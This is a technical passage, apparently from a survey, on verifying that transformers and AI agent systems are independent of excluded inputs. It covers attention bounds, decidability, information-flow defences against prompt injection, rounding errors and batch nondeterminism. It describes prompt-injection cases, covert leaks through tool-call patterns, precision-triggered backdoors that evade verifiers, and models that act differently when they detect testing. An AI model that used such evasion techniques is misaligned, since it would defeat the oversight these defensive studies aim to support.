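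The question is no easier to answer for transformers that decode greedily. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved that a transformer can carry out any computation if it may write as many intermediate tokens (a chain of thought) as it likes. The transformer accepts an input by ending its text with a special token. If an algorithm could always tell whether the text ends, we could also find out whether the transformer accepts the input. If the text never ends, the transformer does not accept, and if it does end, we can generate it and check the last token. But for some of these transformers, no algorithm can determine whether every given input is accepted, so no algorithm can tell in every case whether greedily decoded text ends.

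Limited precision removes this obstacle for the four-number loop, but not here. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the simulation keeps its memory in the generated tokens rather than in the activations. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that a fixed total number of bits for the weights is enough, as long as the text the model can look back on can grow without limit.

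A maximum number of tokens guarantees that generation stops, but the length can still depend on an excluded part of the prompt, *s*. Suppose the end token has a probability of 0.1 at each step when *s* = 0 and 0.2 when *s* = 1. If the maximum is high enough to make little difference, generation takes about 10 steps on average when *s* = 0 and 5 when *s* = 1. For random generation, stopping-time independence therefore has to mean that the probability of each length is the same for every value of *s*.

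## What can be proved for transformers and language models?

Most language models are transformers, networks whose layers pass information between the positions of a text. Each token enters as a vector, called its embedding. In every layer, attention heads combine vectors from different positions. A head computes three vectors at each position, called the query, key and value. To update position *i*, it takes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at each position *j*, which gives a score tⱼ. Softmax, introduced earlier for class probabilities, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, with the weight of position *j* proportional to exp(tⱼ). The head's output at position *i* is the weighted average of the values. The rest of each layer, including a small feedforward network, works on one position at a time. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads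 each.

### What the causal mask guarantees

A model that generates text normally has a causal mask, which restricts attention at position *i* to positions 1 to *i*. This makes the output at position *i* exactly independent of every later token, whatever the weights are. Before the first layer, the vector at position *i* depends only on token *i*. If the vectors at positions 1 to *i* depend only on tokens 1 to *i* before a layer, they still do after it, because the layer computes them without using vectors from later positions. The argument fails only if some other operation mixes positions, such as a mixture-of-experts layer in which tokens compete for places.

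Suppose a prompt contains three essays, and the model outputs a grade after each one. The causal mask prevents the first grade from depending on the second or third essay, but the third grade can depend on all three. A model's answer comes after its whole prompt, so the mask never makes the answer independent of any part of the prompt.

An engineer could also mask an excluded passage, but the mask would have to hide it from all later positions in all layers. If the mask hid the passage only from the position that gives the answer, a position in between could pick up the information in one layer and pass it on in the next. With a complete mask, the answer does not depend on the words of the passage, although it may still depend on the passage's length, which shifts the positions of later tokens. Deleting the passage would have much the same effect.

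### Why visible tokens nearly always count

Softmax never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, since the exponential of any number is positive. Suppose a head reads two tokens with scores of 0 and −10 and values *x* and *s*. Its output is about

0.999955x + 0.000045s.

For the output to be exactly independent of *s*, another part of the network would have to cancel it. For example, a second head's output could contain the same multiple of *s*, and a later layer could subtract it. Nothing in training would make that cancellation exact. Tolerance independence is easier, because the output changes by less than 0.0001 as *s* ranges from −1 to 1.

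Small weights can add up, however. If 10,000 tokens have a score of −10 and one has a score of 0, the 10,000 together receive 31 per cent of the weight. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, gives a general limit. If one token's score exceeds every other by at least γ, the other *n* − 1 tokens together receive at most

(n − 1)e^(−γ) / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−γ)).

To keep the limit fixed, the lead γ has to grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

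### The worst case for a single head

Ataei also worked out when the largest possible output of one head can be computed efficiently. The easy case is a fixed query, meaning that the token at the reading position does not vary. Let gⱼ be the value at position *j*, measured along whichever direction of the output we care about. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when

exp(t₁)(g₁ − λ) + … + exp(tₙ)(gₙ − λ) > 0.

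Each term depends on only one token, so we can choose the worst replacement for each token separately. If 50 excluded tokens each have 1,000 possible replacements, there are 10¹⁵⁰ combinations, but testing one value of λ requires computing only about 50,000 terms. About 20 tests locate the largest output to within a millionth of its possible range. Finding the smallest output the same way gives the exact ε for tolerance independence for this head and prompt.

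This applies directly to lists of replacement words only in the first layer. In later layers, the vector at one position mixes several tokens, so the vectors no longer vary separately.

The hard case is when a query and a key both vary, because the score is then a product of two unknowns. Ataei proved that finding the worst case is NP-hard even for two tokens whose coordinates vary over ranges. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a bound within 1/200 of the output's range once the score can change by a little over 1.

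Efficient bounds can still be good when the changes are small. Ataei tested a new type of bound on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, allowing small changes to each head's input vectors. On every head, the bound was tighter than those from two standard bound-propagation methods, typically by a factor of four to twenty. The bounds apply to individual heads, not to GPT-2's choice of the next word.

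### Verifying whole transformers

For a whole transformer, a verifier has to carry bounds through every product and every softmax. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, improved the bounds for products. If *q* and *k* both lie between −1 and 1, then

qk ≤ 1 + q − k  and  qk ≤ 1 − q + k.

An earlier method always used the first bound. At *q* = 1 and *k* = −1, that bound gives 3, while the second gives the exact product, −1. Liu and colleagues write the smaller of the two bounds with a ReLU and then apply the usual linear relaxation for ReLUs. The result is a mixture of the two bounds, which an optimiser adjusts for each product until the property is proved or time runs out.

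They tested this on ten networks of up to six layers that judge whether a review is positive. Two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. In each of 1,400 problems, the verifier searched for the largest distance it could let one word's embedding move and still prove that the decision would not change. The new bounds made little difference in one-layer networks, but in six-layer networks the proved distance was up to 3.6 times the earlier method's.

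*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the tightest bound for softmax that can be computed from the ranges of the scores alone. In the worst case, the tokens with the highest values have scores at their upper limits, and all others have scores at their lower limits. After sorting the values, a verifier therefore has to try only *n* + 1 combinations for *n* tokens, instead of 2ⁿ. With this bound, the verifier could certify more decisions of small attention networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

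The 2026 verification competition gives an idea of the sizes that verifiers work with. Its benchmarks that involve transformers or text include these, as Ladner and colleagues describe them:

| Network | Parameters | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| two image transformers with 2 and 3 layers | 68,000–76,000 | every colour value, by 1/255 |
| image generators, some with a transformer, joined to a network that checks the image | 500,000–68 million | 5 inputs, within small ranges |
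| image generator joined to a controller for taxiing aircraft, including a transformer | 203,000 | 4 inputs, within limited ranges |
| sentence classifiers that receive embeddings from a language model | 4,000 | 30 numbers, within a box |

The networks in the first benchmark are deliberately shallow and narrow, and they use a simpler operation in place of one of the transformer's standard ones. The proof for the sentence classifiers does not cover the language model that produces the embeddings.

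Mixtral, the open language model discussed earlier, has about 600,000 times as many parameters as the larger of the two image transformers. The input regions would also have to be larger. Letting one word's embedding move a short distance tests only robustness. To prove independence from the word, a verifier would have to show that the decision stays the same whichever word in the vocabulary replaces it, and for a passage it would have to show this for every combination of replacement words. No existing verifier comes close to doing this for a deployed language model.

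### Is the question decidable?

Theorists have studied the simpler question of whether a transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts any text at all. Deciding independence is at least as hard. Suppose the transformer accepts a text when its final score *y* is positive. We can add an excluded input *s*, which is 0 or 1, and change the score to *y* − ReLU(*y* − *s*), which is the smaller of *y* and *s*. The new transformer rejects everything when *s* = 0 and accepts the same texts as the old one when *s* = 1. Its decision is therefore independent of *s* exactly when the old transformer accepts nothing.

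The answer depends on the precision of the arithmetic, the type of attention and the permitted length of the text. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers whose attention averages the values at the top-scoring positions and ignores the rest. If these transformers receive detailed information about each token's position, the question is undecidable, even if the number of bits used in the arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

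*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is also undecidable for softmax transformers with just two attention layers, no positional information and no mask. Such transformers can do arithmetic on token counts. If all attention scores are equal, a head computes a plain average, such as the fraction of tokens that are *b*. A ReLU network can keep this fraction at the positions that hold an *a* and set it to zero elsewhere. Averaging again gives the fraction of *a*s times the fraction of *b*s. For the text *aabbb*, this is 2/5 · 3/5 = 6/25. In this way a transformer can check whether the counts solve a polynomial equation, and no algorithm can tell for every such equation whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

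With a fixed number of bits, the question becomes decidable but stays very hard. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved that it is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers whose heads read only the position with the highest score. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. A transformer whose size is polynomial in *n* can require its input to count so high in binary that the shortest text it accepts has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for *n* = 10.

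The difficulty of verification depends on how attention heads break ties. If each head reads only earlier positions and picks the latest of the top-scoring ones, the transformer can find the previous number in the count and compare it with the current one. If each head picks the earliest instead, the problem's complexity drops to NEXP. According to *Unique Hard Attention* (2025), softmax transformers with finite precision can recognise the same sets of texts as transformers that pick the earliest. That does not settle how hard softmax transformers are to verify, because translating one kind into the other may make the network much larger.

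| Transformer | Texts | Is any text accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| averages top-scoring positions, precision unlimited or logarithmic | any length | undecidable |
| the same | up to *n* tokens, *n* in unary | NP-complete |
| the same | up to *n* tokens, *n* in binary | NEXP-complete |
| softmax, two attention layers, no positions or mask | any length | undecidable |
| softmax or averaging, fixed number of bits, repeating position codes | any length | in NEXP |
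| reads one top-scoring position | any length | EXPSPACE-complete |
| reads one earlier position, the earliest if tied | any length | in NEXP |

Bergsträßer and colleagues also proved that deciding whether two of their transformers accept the same texts is EXPSPACE-complete. This gives a way to decide some independence questions. To check whether a transformer ever distinguishes the token *c* from the token *b*, one can compare it with a copy in which *c* has the embedding of *b*. The two accept the same texts exactly when the original never distinguishes the tokens.

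A real language model has a maximum input length, so in principle a computer could try every input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and only 1,000 positions, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs.

### Verifying programs instead of weights

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (February 2026), Jiang, Hague and colleagues instead verified short programs in C-RASP, a language designed to express what transformers can learn from short texts and still do correctly on longer ones. A C-RASP program counts how often conditions have held so far and compares the counts. For example, it can accept a text if *a* has occurred more often than *b*.

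The tool translates these programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control systems, and passes the result to Kind 2, an existing model checker. It can check whether two programs accept the same texts, or whether one accepts only texts that the other accepts, and the check covers texts of every length. If the property being checked does not hold, the tool returns a text as a counterexample.

The tool could therefore check independence with the altered-copy method. To test whether a program distinguishes *b* from *c* in texts made of *a*, *b* and *c*, it would compare the program with a copy that treats every *c* as a *b*. A program that accepts texts with more *a*s than *b*s and *c*s combined agrees with its copy on every text, so it does not distinguish the two letters. A program that accepts texts with more *a*s than *b*s does distinguish them, because it accepts *ac* while its copy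 treats *ac* as *ab* and rejects it.

Jiang and colleagues also used the checks to find programs. A search makes random changes to a program, keeping mainly those that fit a set of examples better. When Kind 2 finds a counterexample, the tool adds it to the examples and the search continues. In one experiment, the tool looked for a small program equivalent to a given one. It succeeded for 15 of 18 textbook languages within its 300-second limit, and verification took 10 to 91 seconds in total for each. In a second experiment, the program had to fit labelled examples and stay within a partial specification, and the tool succeeded for 11 of the 18.

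The general problem is undecidable for C-RASP too, so some checks may never finish. A larger limitation is that the search learns each program from example texts instead of extracting it from a trained transformer's weights. A proof about the program applies to a transformer only if someone also proves that the two always give the same output.

### Keeping text out of the context

Nobody can prove that a language model ignores part of its context, so several groups have designed systems that keep excluded text out of the context. As with a missing input slot, the model cannot depend on text it never receives, whatever its weights.

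*SPA* (2026) describes two common kinds of requirement. Confidentiality means that secrets must not reach people who lack permission to see them. Integrity means that untrustworthy text must not influence actions that need trustworthy inputs. For instance, an email assistant should not follow an instruction to forward files that appears in a stranger's message.

Information-flow control enforces such rules with labels, much like the Batch Isolation Checker, but it treats the language model as a single operation whose output may depend on everything in its context. In FIDES, a design from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), a response therefore takes the labels of all the messages and tool descriptions that the model received. *ACE* (2025) applies the same principle to systems that combine a language model with several apps. In *APPA* (2026), labels can only become more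 restrictive as a task goes on, and the guarantee does not rely on the model behaving well.

This rule's weakness is that labels accumulate. Once an assistant has read one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted. Eventually every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion. Strict rules can then stop an assistant from doing legitimate work, such as following instructions in a software manual.

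Designers therefore try to keep the contexts separate from the start. An early example is the f-secure system in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024), which lets only trusted information into the planning stage. In one test case, a comparable system called SecGPT leaked a private file and f-secure did not.

Simon Willison's dual-LLM pattern uses two models. A privileged model can use tools but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot use tools. If a user asks for a summary of the day's emails, the privileged model writes a plan to fetch the emails, have the quarantined model summarise them, and show the result to the user. The privileged model refers to the summary by a variable name and never reads it, so the plan does not depend on what the emails contain, although the summary does. *Language-Based Agent Control*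 (2026) generalises the pattern by letting the quarantined model use tools, with labels restricting which calls it may make after it has read untrusted text.

The system can still leak if a later step depends on the excluded text. Suppose a program asks the quarantined model about each bit of a 64-bit secret and calls one of two public tools depending on the answer. No secret text reaches the tools, but anyone who can see which tools ran learns the secret in 64 steps. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), FIDES's confidentiality guarantee does not cover such leaks. The calculus is a small programming language for these systems, and its labels do track such decisions. It guarantees a form of non-interference for random outputs, comparing probabilities instead of single responses. Like the weaker requirement discussed for loops, this guarantee does not cover what an observer can learn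 when a program never stops.

The system can also run the model more than once, producing the public response without the secret and the private response with it, which roughly doubles the computation. Ten separately protected sources could require up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs, one for each combination. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that methods based on repeated runs or on variables add substantial running time, which limits their use where users expect quick replies. It also describes a third type, in which a language model inspects the record of a task for forbidden flows. This is not a proof, because the inspecting model can be wrong.

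### Dropping labels from text that had no influence

Much of a model's context may have no noticeable effect on a given response. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues for dropping the labels of such context. The method looks for the messages that influenced a response and then generates a new response from those messages alone. The new response is about as useful as the original and needs only the labels of the messages used to generate it.

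Once the selection of messages is fixed, the new response cannot depend on the excluded ones, but the system looked at all the messages to make that selection. Take the network y = x + 0.01 · ReLU(s), where *s* is secret. Suppose the system releases a response computed from *x* alone if *s* had no influence, and withholds the response otherwise. The released number does not depend on *s*, but anyone who receives it learns that *s* was not positive. With ten messages there are 1,024 possible selections, so the selection can reveal up to 10 bits per response. An attacker's message might also affect which other messages the system keeps. Full independence requires a selection rule that does not use the excluded text.

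Generating a new response is still safer than relabelling the old one. Suppose two emails contain the same instruction and the model follows it. Removing either email alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one at a time detects no influence from either. If the system then kept the original response and dropped both labels, it would trust a response that strangers had dictated. If it instead generated a new response with both emails removed, the instruction would not affect that response.

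*GIF* (2026) replaces yes-or-no labels with an influence score, which estimates how much small changes to a passage's embeddings shift the model's output probabilities. A policy can then ignore passages with low scores. Because the score is a local measure, replacing a low-scoring passage with different words can still shift the probabilities a lot, so a low score does not establish tolerance independence from the passage.

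### When the excluded input is a meaning

All of these methods assume that someone can identify the excluded input, but sometimes what needs to be excluded is a meaning that text can convey in many ways. For example, developers may want to prove that a model behaves the same whether or not its prompt suggests that it is being tested, since otherwise its test results would be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. The suggestion could come from a sentence such as "this is an evaluation", an invented company name, an implausibly tidy set of files, or a combination of details that are unremarkable on their own.

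The requirement can still be written as a two-run property. Let *P* be the set of all pairs of texts that make the same request, one with a cue and one without. The model must respond in the same way to both texts in every pair in *P*. For an ordinary excluded input, *P* is easy to define because the two texts differ only at certain positions. When the excluded input is a meaning, nobody has a formula for *P*, so a verifier has no precise property to check.

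One substitute is to check every text on a finite list. With 1,000 requests and 20 ways of hinting at a test, 1,000 runs without hints and 20,000 with them prove whether those hints change a deterministic model's output on those requests, but they prove nothing about other hints.

Another is a region around known examples. In the competition's sentence benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, the designers took sentences of a given type, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. They generated rewordings meant to preserve the meaning, turned them into embeddings, and found the smallest box containing the embeddings for each sentence. The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same class.

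A box only approximates a meaning. If two rewordings have the embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (0, 1), which may be the embedding of a sentence that means something else. A third rewording at (2, 1) lies outside the box, so the proof does not cover it. Boxes for texts with and without a test cue would have the same two problems.

One could also look for the meaning inside the model. Researchers sometimes train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept from a network's activations, and treat the direction it finds as the concept. Ataei's bounds can give an upper limit on how far an attention head moves the activations in that direction. An engineer could also delete the activations' component in that direction at every position in one layer. All later layers would then be exactly independent of the component's value at that layer. But if two activations *p* and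 *q* both rise when a prompt looks like a test, and the probe uses only *p*, deleting *p* leaves the same information in *q*.

Some cues cannot be removed, even in principle, without changing the request. If a task occurs only in tests, the request itself is the cue, much as a postcode can stand in for race. Someone then has to decide which differences between requests the model may respond to.

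## Does a proof about the model hold for the program that runs?

Most of the proofs described so far treat a network as a function on real numbers. A computer stores each number with a limited number of binary digits and rounds the results of most additions and multiplications. A property proved for the function can therefore fail for the program that computes it.

### The running example in double precision

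Over the real numbers, the running example outputs *x* for every *s*. Double precision, the usual 64-bit floating-point format, keeps 53 significant binary digits. With *x* = 0.1, a program using this format computes the following (h₂ and h₄ are zero in both runs):

| s | h₁ | h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.10000000000000009 |

When *s* = 1, the program adds 0.1 and 1. The numbers it can store between 1 and 2 are about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so it rounds the sum and loses the last four binary digits of *x*. Subtracting 1 does not restore them. The two runs have the same *x* but different outputs, so the program does not have exact independence. If the decision is yes when *y* exceeds 0.1, the program does not have decision independence either.

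Larger values of *s* cause larger rounding errors. In single precision, the 32-bit format that most machine learning software uses by default, *x* = 0.1 and *s* = 1,000,000 give an output of 0.125. With *s* = 100,000,000, the output is 0 for every *x* between 0 and 1.

### Which guarantees survive rounding?

A proof by dependency analysis holds for the program, because it uses no rules of real arithmetic. If no path leads from *s* to a unit, two runs that differ only in *s* compute that unit from the same numbers and round in the same way, as long as they perform the same operations in the same order. A proof based on a zero weight also needs *s* to be finite, because zero times infinity in floating-point arithmetic gives "not a number", which spreads through later sums.

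Exact independence can hold despite rounding if a ReLU blocks the influence of *s*. For example, suppose *s* lies between −1 and 1 and reaches the output only through ReLU(*s* − 5). Rounding cannot make *s* − 5 positive, so the unit outputs exactly zero in every run. In the running example, independence requires two units to cancel exactly, and rounding prevents this.

Tolerance independence carries over to the program with a slightly larger ε. In the running example, if *x* is between 0 and 1 and *s* is between −1 and 1, at most two additions per run need rounding, and each rounding changes the result by at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The outputs of two runs with the same *x* therefore differ by less than 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. In general, if the real-number network has tolerance independence with some ε, and the program's outputs are always within δ of the network's, then the program has tolerance independence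 with ε + 2δ. Decision independence also carries over wherever the winning score leads by more than 2δ.

A proof that a loop stops can fail too. Suppose a loop repeatedly replaces a counter *c* with ReLU(*c* − 1) until it reaches zero, which always happens over the real numbers. In single precision, the loop never stops if *c* starts at 33,554,432. The exact result of subtracting 1 is halfway between two numbers that the format can store, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back up to 33,554,432.

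### Verified networks that fail when run

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found counterexamples to properties that a complete verifier, MIPVerify, had declared proved. The properties were the robustness of small image classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Jia and Rinard darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that small changes would not alter its class. They then took the permitted change that left the correct class with the smallest lead, and added random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ until rounding errors changed the predicted class.

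The search covered 32 images from each dataset and five implementations of convolution, all available in PyTorch. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, including 32 of 64 for a fast method with unusually large rounding errors but only 8 of 64 for ordinary matrix multiplication on a GPU. So a proof that fails for one implementation may still hold for another.

Jia and Rinard had to search for images at the edge of what the verifier would accept. No such search is needed for exact independence, because any rounding error in the output that depends on *s* violates it.

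A cautious verifier may leave enough slack to absorb rounding errors. Murray (2026) tested this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using a certifier that multiplies an upper bound on the network's slope by the size of the permitted change. It certifies an image if the winning class's lead is larger than the product, and the slope bound is usually larger than necessary. For three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for permitted changes of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. A search starting from the test images found none at the sizes people normally use, 0.141 to 0.3.

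Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect at the output. Over the real numbers this changes almost nothing, but the program loses digits, as it does with a large *s* in the running example. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the program put in a different class. Similar changes to the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates.

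Someone who controls the weights can also make a network detect how it is being run. A unit that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ outputs 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, where 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used such units to switch on backdoors in an MNIST network. One version was 98.11 per cent accurate in double precision and 0.11 per cent in single precision.

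Other versions detected the order of additions, which can depend on the batch size. One of them was 98.11 per cent accurate on a GPU when it processed ten images at a time, and 0.11 per cent accurate when it processed one at a time. Nearly every decision therefore depended on the batch size, which is not one of the network's inputs.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on these networks. All eight reliably detected the easiest of the order-based backdoors, but none reliably detected the precision-based one or the hardest order-based one. The hardest order-based backdoor was not active in any of the eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size they tried, but they argue that a verifier should still detect it because it is hard to know every order a system might use. They also proved that simple bound propagation is sound for a program with a fixed order of operations if the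 verifier follows the same order, precision and rounding rules.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

Murray also developed a certifier that allows for rounding. It starts from the lead that the program actually computes for the known input, and certifies the input if

lead − slope bound × permitted change − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

E₁ limits how much rounding can change the lead at the known input, and E₂ limits the change at every other input in the region. Both are needed because the slope bound holds only for the real-number network, so the argument uses E₁ to go from the program to that network at the known input, and E₂ to return to the program at the other inputs. The certifier also checks that no number in the calculation can become too large for the format.

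The table shows what percentage of test images Murray could certify for networks in single precision. In the last column, the certifier also runs each image in double precision and uses measurements from that run to tighten the rounding bounds.

| Network | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
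| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

The certifier takes a few milliseconds per image and rejects all the false certificates described above. But in 16-bit arithmetic, its rounding bounds are so large that it certifies nothing. Rounding bounds like these could also supply the δ for a proof of tolerance independence.

Another option is to choose numbers that need no rounding. If *x* and *s* are multiples of 1/256 between −1 and 1, double precision can store every sum in the running example exactly, so independence holds exactly in the program for those inputs. Jia and Rinard suggest a general version, in which all activations are multiples of one fixed step and all weights are multiples of another. If the product of the two steps is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding the output to the nearest multiple of that product removes the error.

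One can also verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests eight verifiers that analyze floating-point arithmetic in C programs directly. Its benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 problems, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters.

One problem is whether a larger input to the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), can ever give a smaller output. It cannot over the real numbers, but in single precision an input of 15 gives 0.9375, while a slightly larger input of about 15.000003 gives only about 0.93749994. The program therefore violates monotonicity, which, like non-interference, is a property that compares two runs.

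With 15 minutes of processor time per problem, the tools answered an average of 11 per cent of the problems correctly and 3 per cent wrongly. CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Of 296 problems about networks trained for control tasks, such as docking a spacecraft, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none. Fixed precision does not make exact independence harder to decide in principle, as explained earlier, but verifiers that assume real numbers can handle much larger networks than these tools can.

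### When does a counterexample count?

The organisers of the verification competition have to decide whether a counterexample is valid when rounding affects the answer. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by a small fixed amount. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem. If a property holds for every input up to 1 but fails at 1.00001, one tool could prove the property while another submitted a counterexample, and the organisers might have to accept both.

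In 2026, the input had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers ran it through the network on a processor of the tool's chosen machine, using a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files, and then checked the output:

- If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample counted as correct, and a tool that claimed to have proved the property lost 150 points. A correct answer earned 10.
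- If the output violated the property only when the organisers allowed an error of 10⁻⁴, the tool still earned its 10 points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

Ladner and colleagues concede that this does not settle borderline cases. The reference run also rounds, so its output can differ from the real-number output that many verifiers reason about. Running the network differently might reverse the verdict on a counterexample very close to the limit. Using the same software each time makes the results reproducible, but they still depend on the implementation.

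Exact independence would be a poor benchmark under these rules. In single precision with *x* = 0.1, the running example outputs about 0.1 when *s* = 0 and about 0.10000002 when *s* = 1. These two runs would count as a correct counterexample, so a verifier that had proved independence over the real numbers would lose 150 points. A benchmark for tolerance independence, with ε well above the rounding error, would avoid this.

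### When the output depends on other people's traffic

Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. GPUs split long sums into parts, and the fastest way to split them depends on how much work there is. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which concludes that language model services give varying answers mainly because their batch size varies with load.

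*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens. For each operation, the software that serves a model chooses a kernel, a routine that runs on the GPU, according to quantities such as the number of tokens in the batch. Two kernels can add the same numbers in different orders and so round differently. If two possible next tokens are almost tied, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may change as a result. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on SGLang, a widely used serving program, its answers changed for 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

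A user's output can thus depend on how much other people are sending, even if it does not depend on what they write. The Batch Isolation Checker would not detect this dependence on load, because it examines only the model file. With dynamic quantisation, described earlier, the output can also depend on the values in other people's requests.

*CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request gets exactly the same output whatever else is in the batch and wherever the request is placed in it. Kernels usually achieve this by fixing the order of additions for all batch sizes, which prevents the software from choosing the fastest kernel for each batch.

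Estimates of the slowdown vary widely. Xin and colleagues found that the batch-invariant modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per output token as the standard settings. *LLM-42* reports that when a single request needs this guarantee, the whole batch has to use the slower kernels, and throughput falls by 56 per cent.

Newer methods slow the program much less. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch fixed and leaves the kernels unchanged, which added 5.4 to 6.9 per cent to the running time in tests with two models. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, took 4 to 17 per cent longer than the standard settings.

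Detent uses a form of dependency analysis. It represents the rules for choosing kernels as a graph, finds the smallest set of values that blocks every path from the batch to a choice, and fixes those values in advance. For the attention operation in Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model, the graph has 8,076 values, and Detent needs to fix only three of them. Fixing them makes the choice of kernels independent of the batch. The proof assumes that each kernel is batch-invariant on its own and that each request's output is mathematically a function of that request alone. The second assumption is false for mixture-of-experts layers in which each expert can process only a limited number of tokens.

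### Can the verifier itself be trusted?

A verifier is also a program, with its own bugs and rounding errors. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among the tools that assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. PyRAT's developers describe their tool as sound for floating-point numbers (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). According to Murray, PyRAT controls the rounding in its own calculations, which is not the same as modelling the rounding in the deployed network.

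Benchmarks with known answers can expose errors in verifiers, but they cannot show that none remain. Manino and colleagues found the answers to some of the problems in NeuroCodeBench by trying every possible 32-bit input. For others, they built networks whose answers they knew in advance, for example from logical formulas. The first version of the benchmark revealed a faulty algorithm in ESBMC, a verifier that Manino and colleagues help to develop. ESBMC's wrong answers then fell from 295 to none in 2024, rose to ten in 2025 and fell to none again in 2026.

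A separate, simpler program could check each of a verifier's answers if the verifier also produced a proof certificate, which the organisers of the neural network competition eventually want to require. For a claim that a property holds, the certificate would list the cases the verifier considered and a reason that settles each one. For the impossible case mentioned earlier, with *x* ≥ 0, *s* ≥ 0 and *x* + *s* < 0, the certificate only has to record that adding the first two conditions gives *x* + *s* ≥ 0, which contradicts the third. A checker can confirm this without knowing how the verifier found it.

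However, certificates can be extremely long. Exact independence is co-NP-complete, so if every network with this property had a short certificate, NP would equal co-NP, which most researchers doubt. Certificates also do not solve the rounding problem, because a checker that uses exact arithmetic would accept a proof that the running example is independent of *s*.

The annual competition for software verifiers, SV-COMP, penalises answers that lack a valid proof. But it checks the proofs with other verifiers, which can also be wrong, so Manino and colleagues relied on known answers instead.

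Researchers can also prove that a verification method is correct using a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. Tobler and colleagues had done this for the certifier that Murray tested, which uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors of its own. The certifier still issued false certificates for deployed networks, because its correctness theorem is about networks that compute with real numbers, without rounding.

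Murray used the proof assistant Rocq to check the theory behind the new certifier, including its treatment of rounding. The only assumptions the proof adds are standard properties of matrix norms. AI tools helped write the formal proof. Murray checked the definitions and the statements of the main theorems, because Rocq can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions but not that it expresses what its author intended.

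Murray's results come from about 2,000 lines of Python that are separate from the formal proof, and nobody has formally proved that this program follows the theory. Murray checked that its real-number calculations exactly match those of Tobler and colleagues' certifier on three image classifiers. The theory does not yet cover activation functions that need rounding, such as the sigmoid, or GPU kernels that merge several operations into one. Its main theorem is about robustness around a known input, so proving independence over a whole region would need a further theorem.
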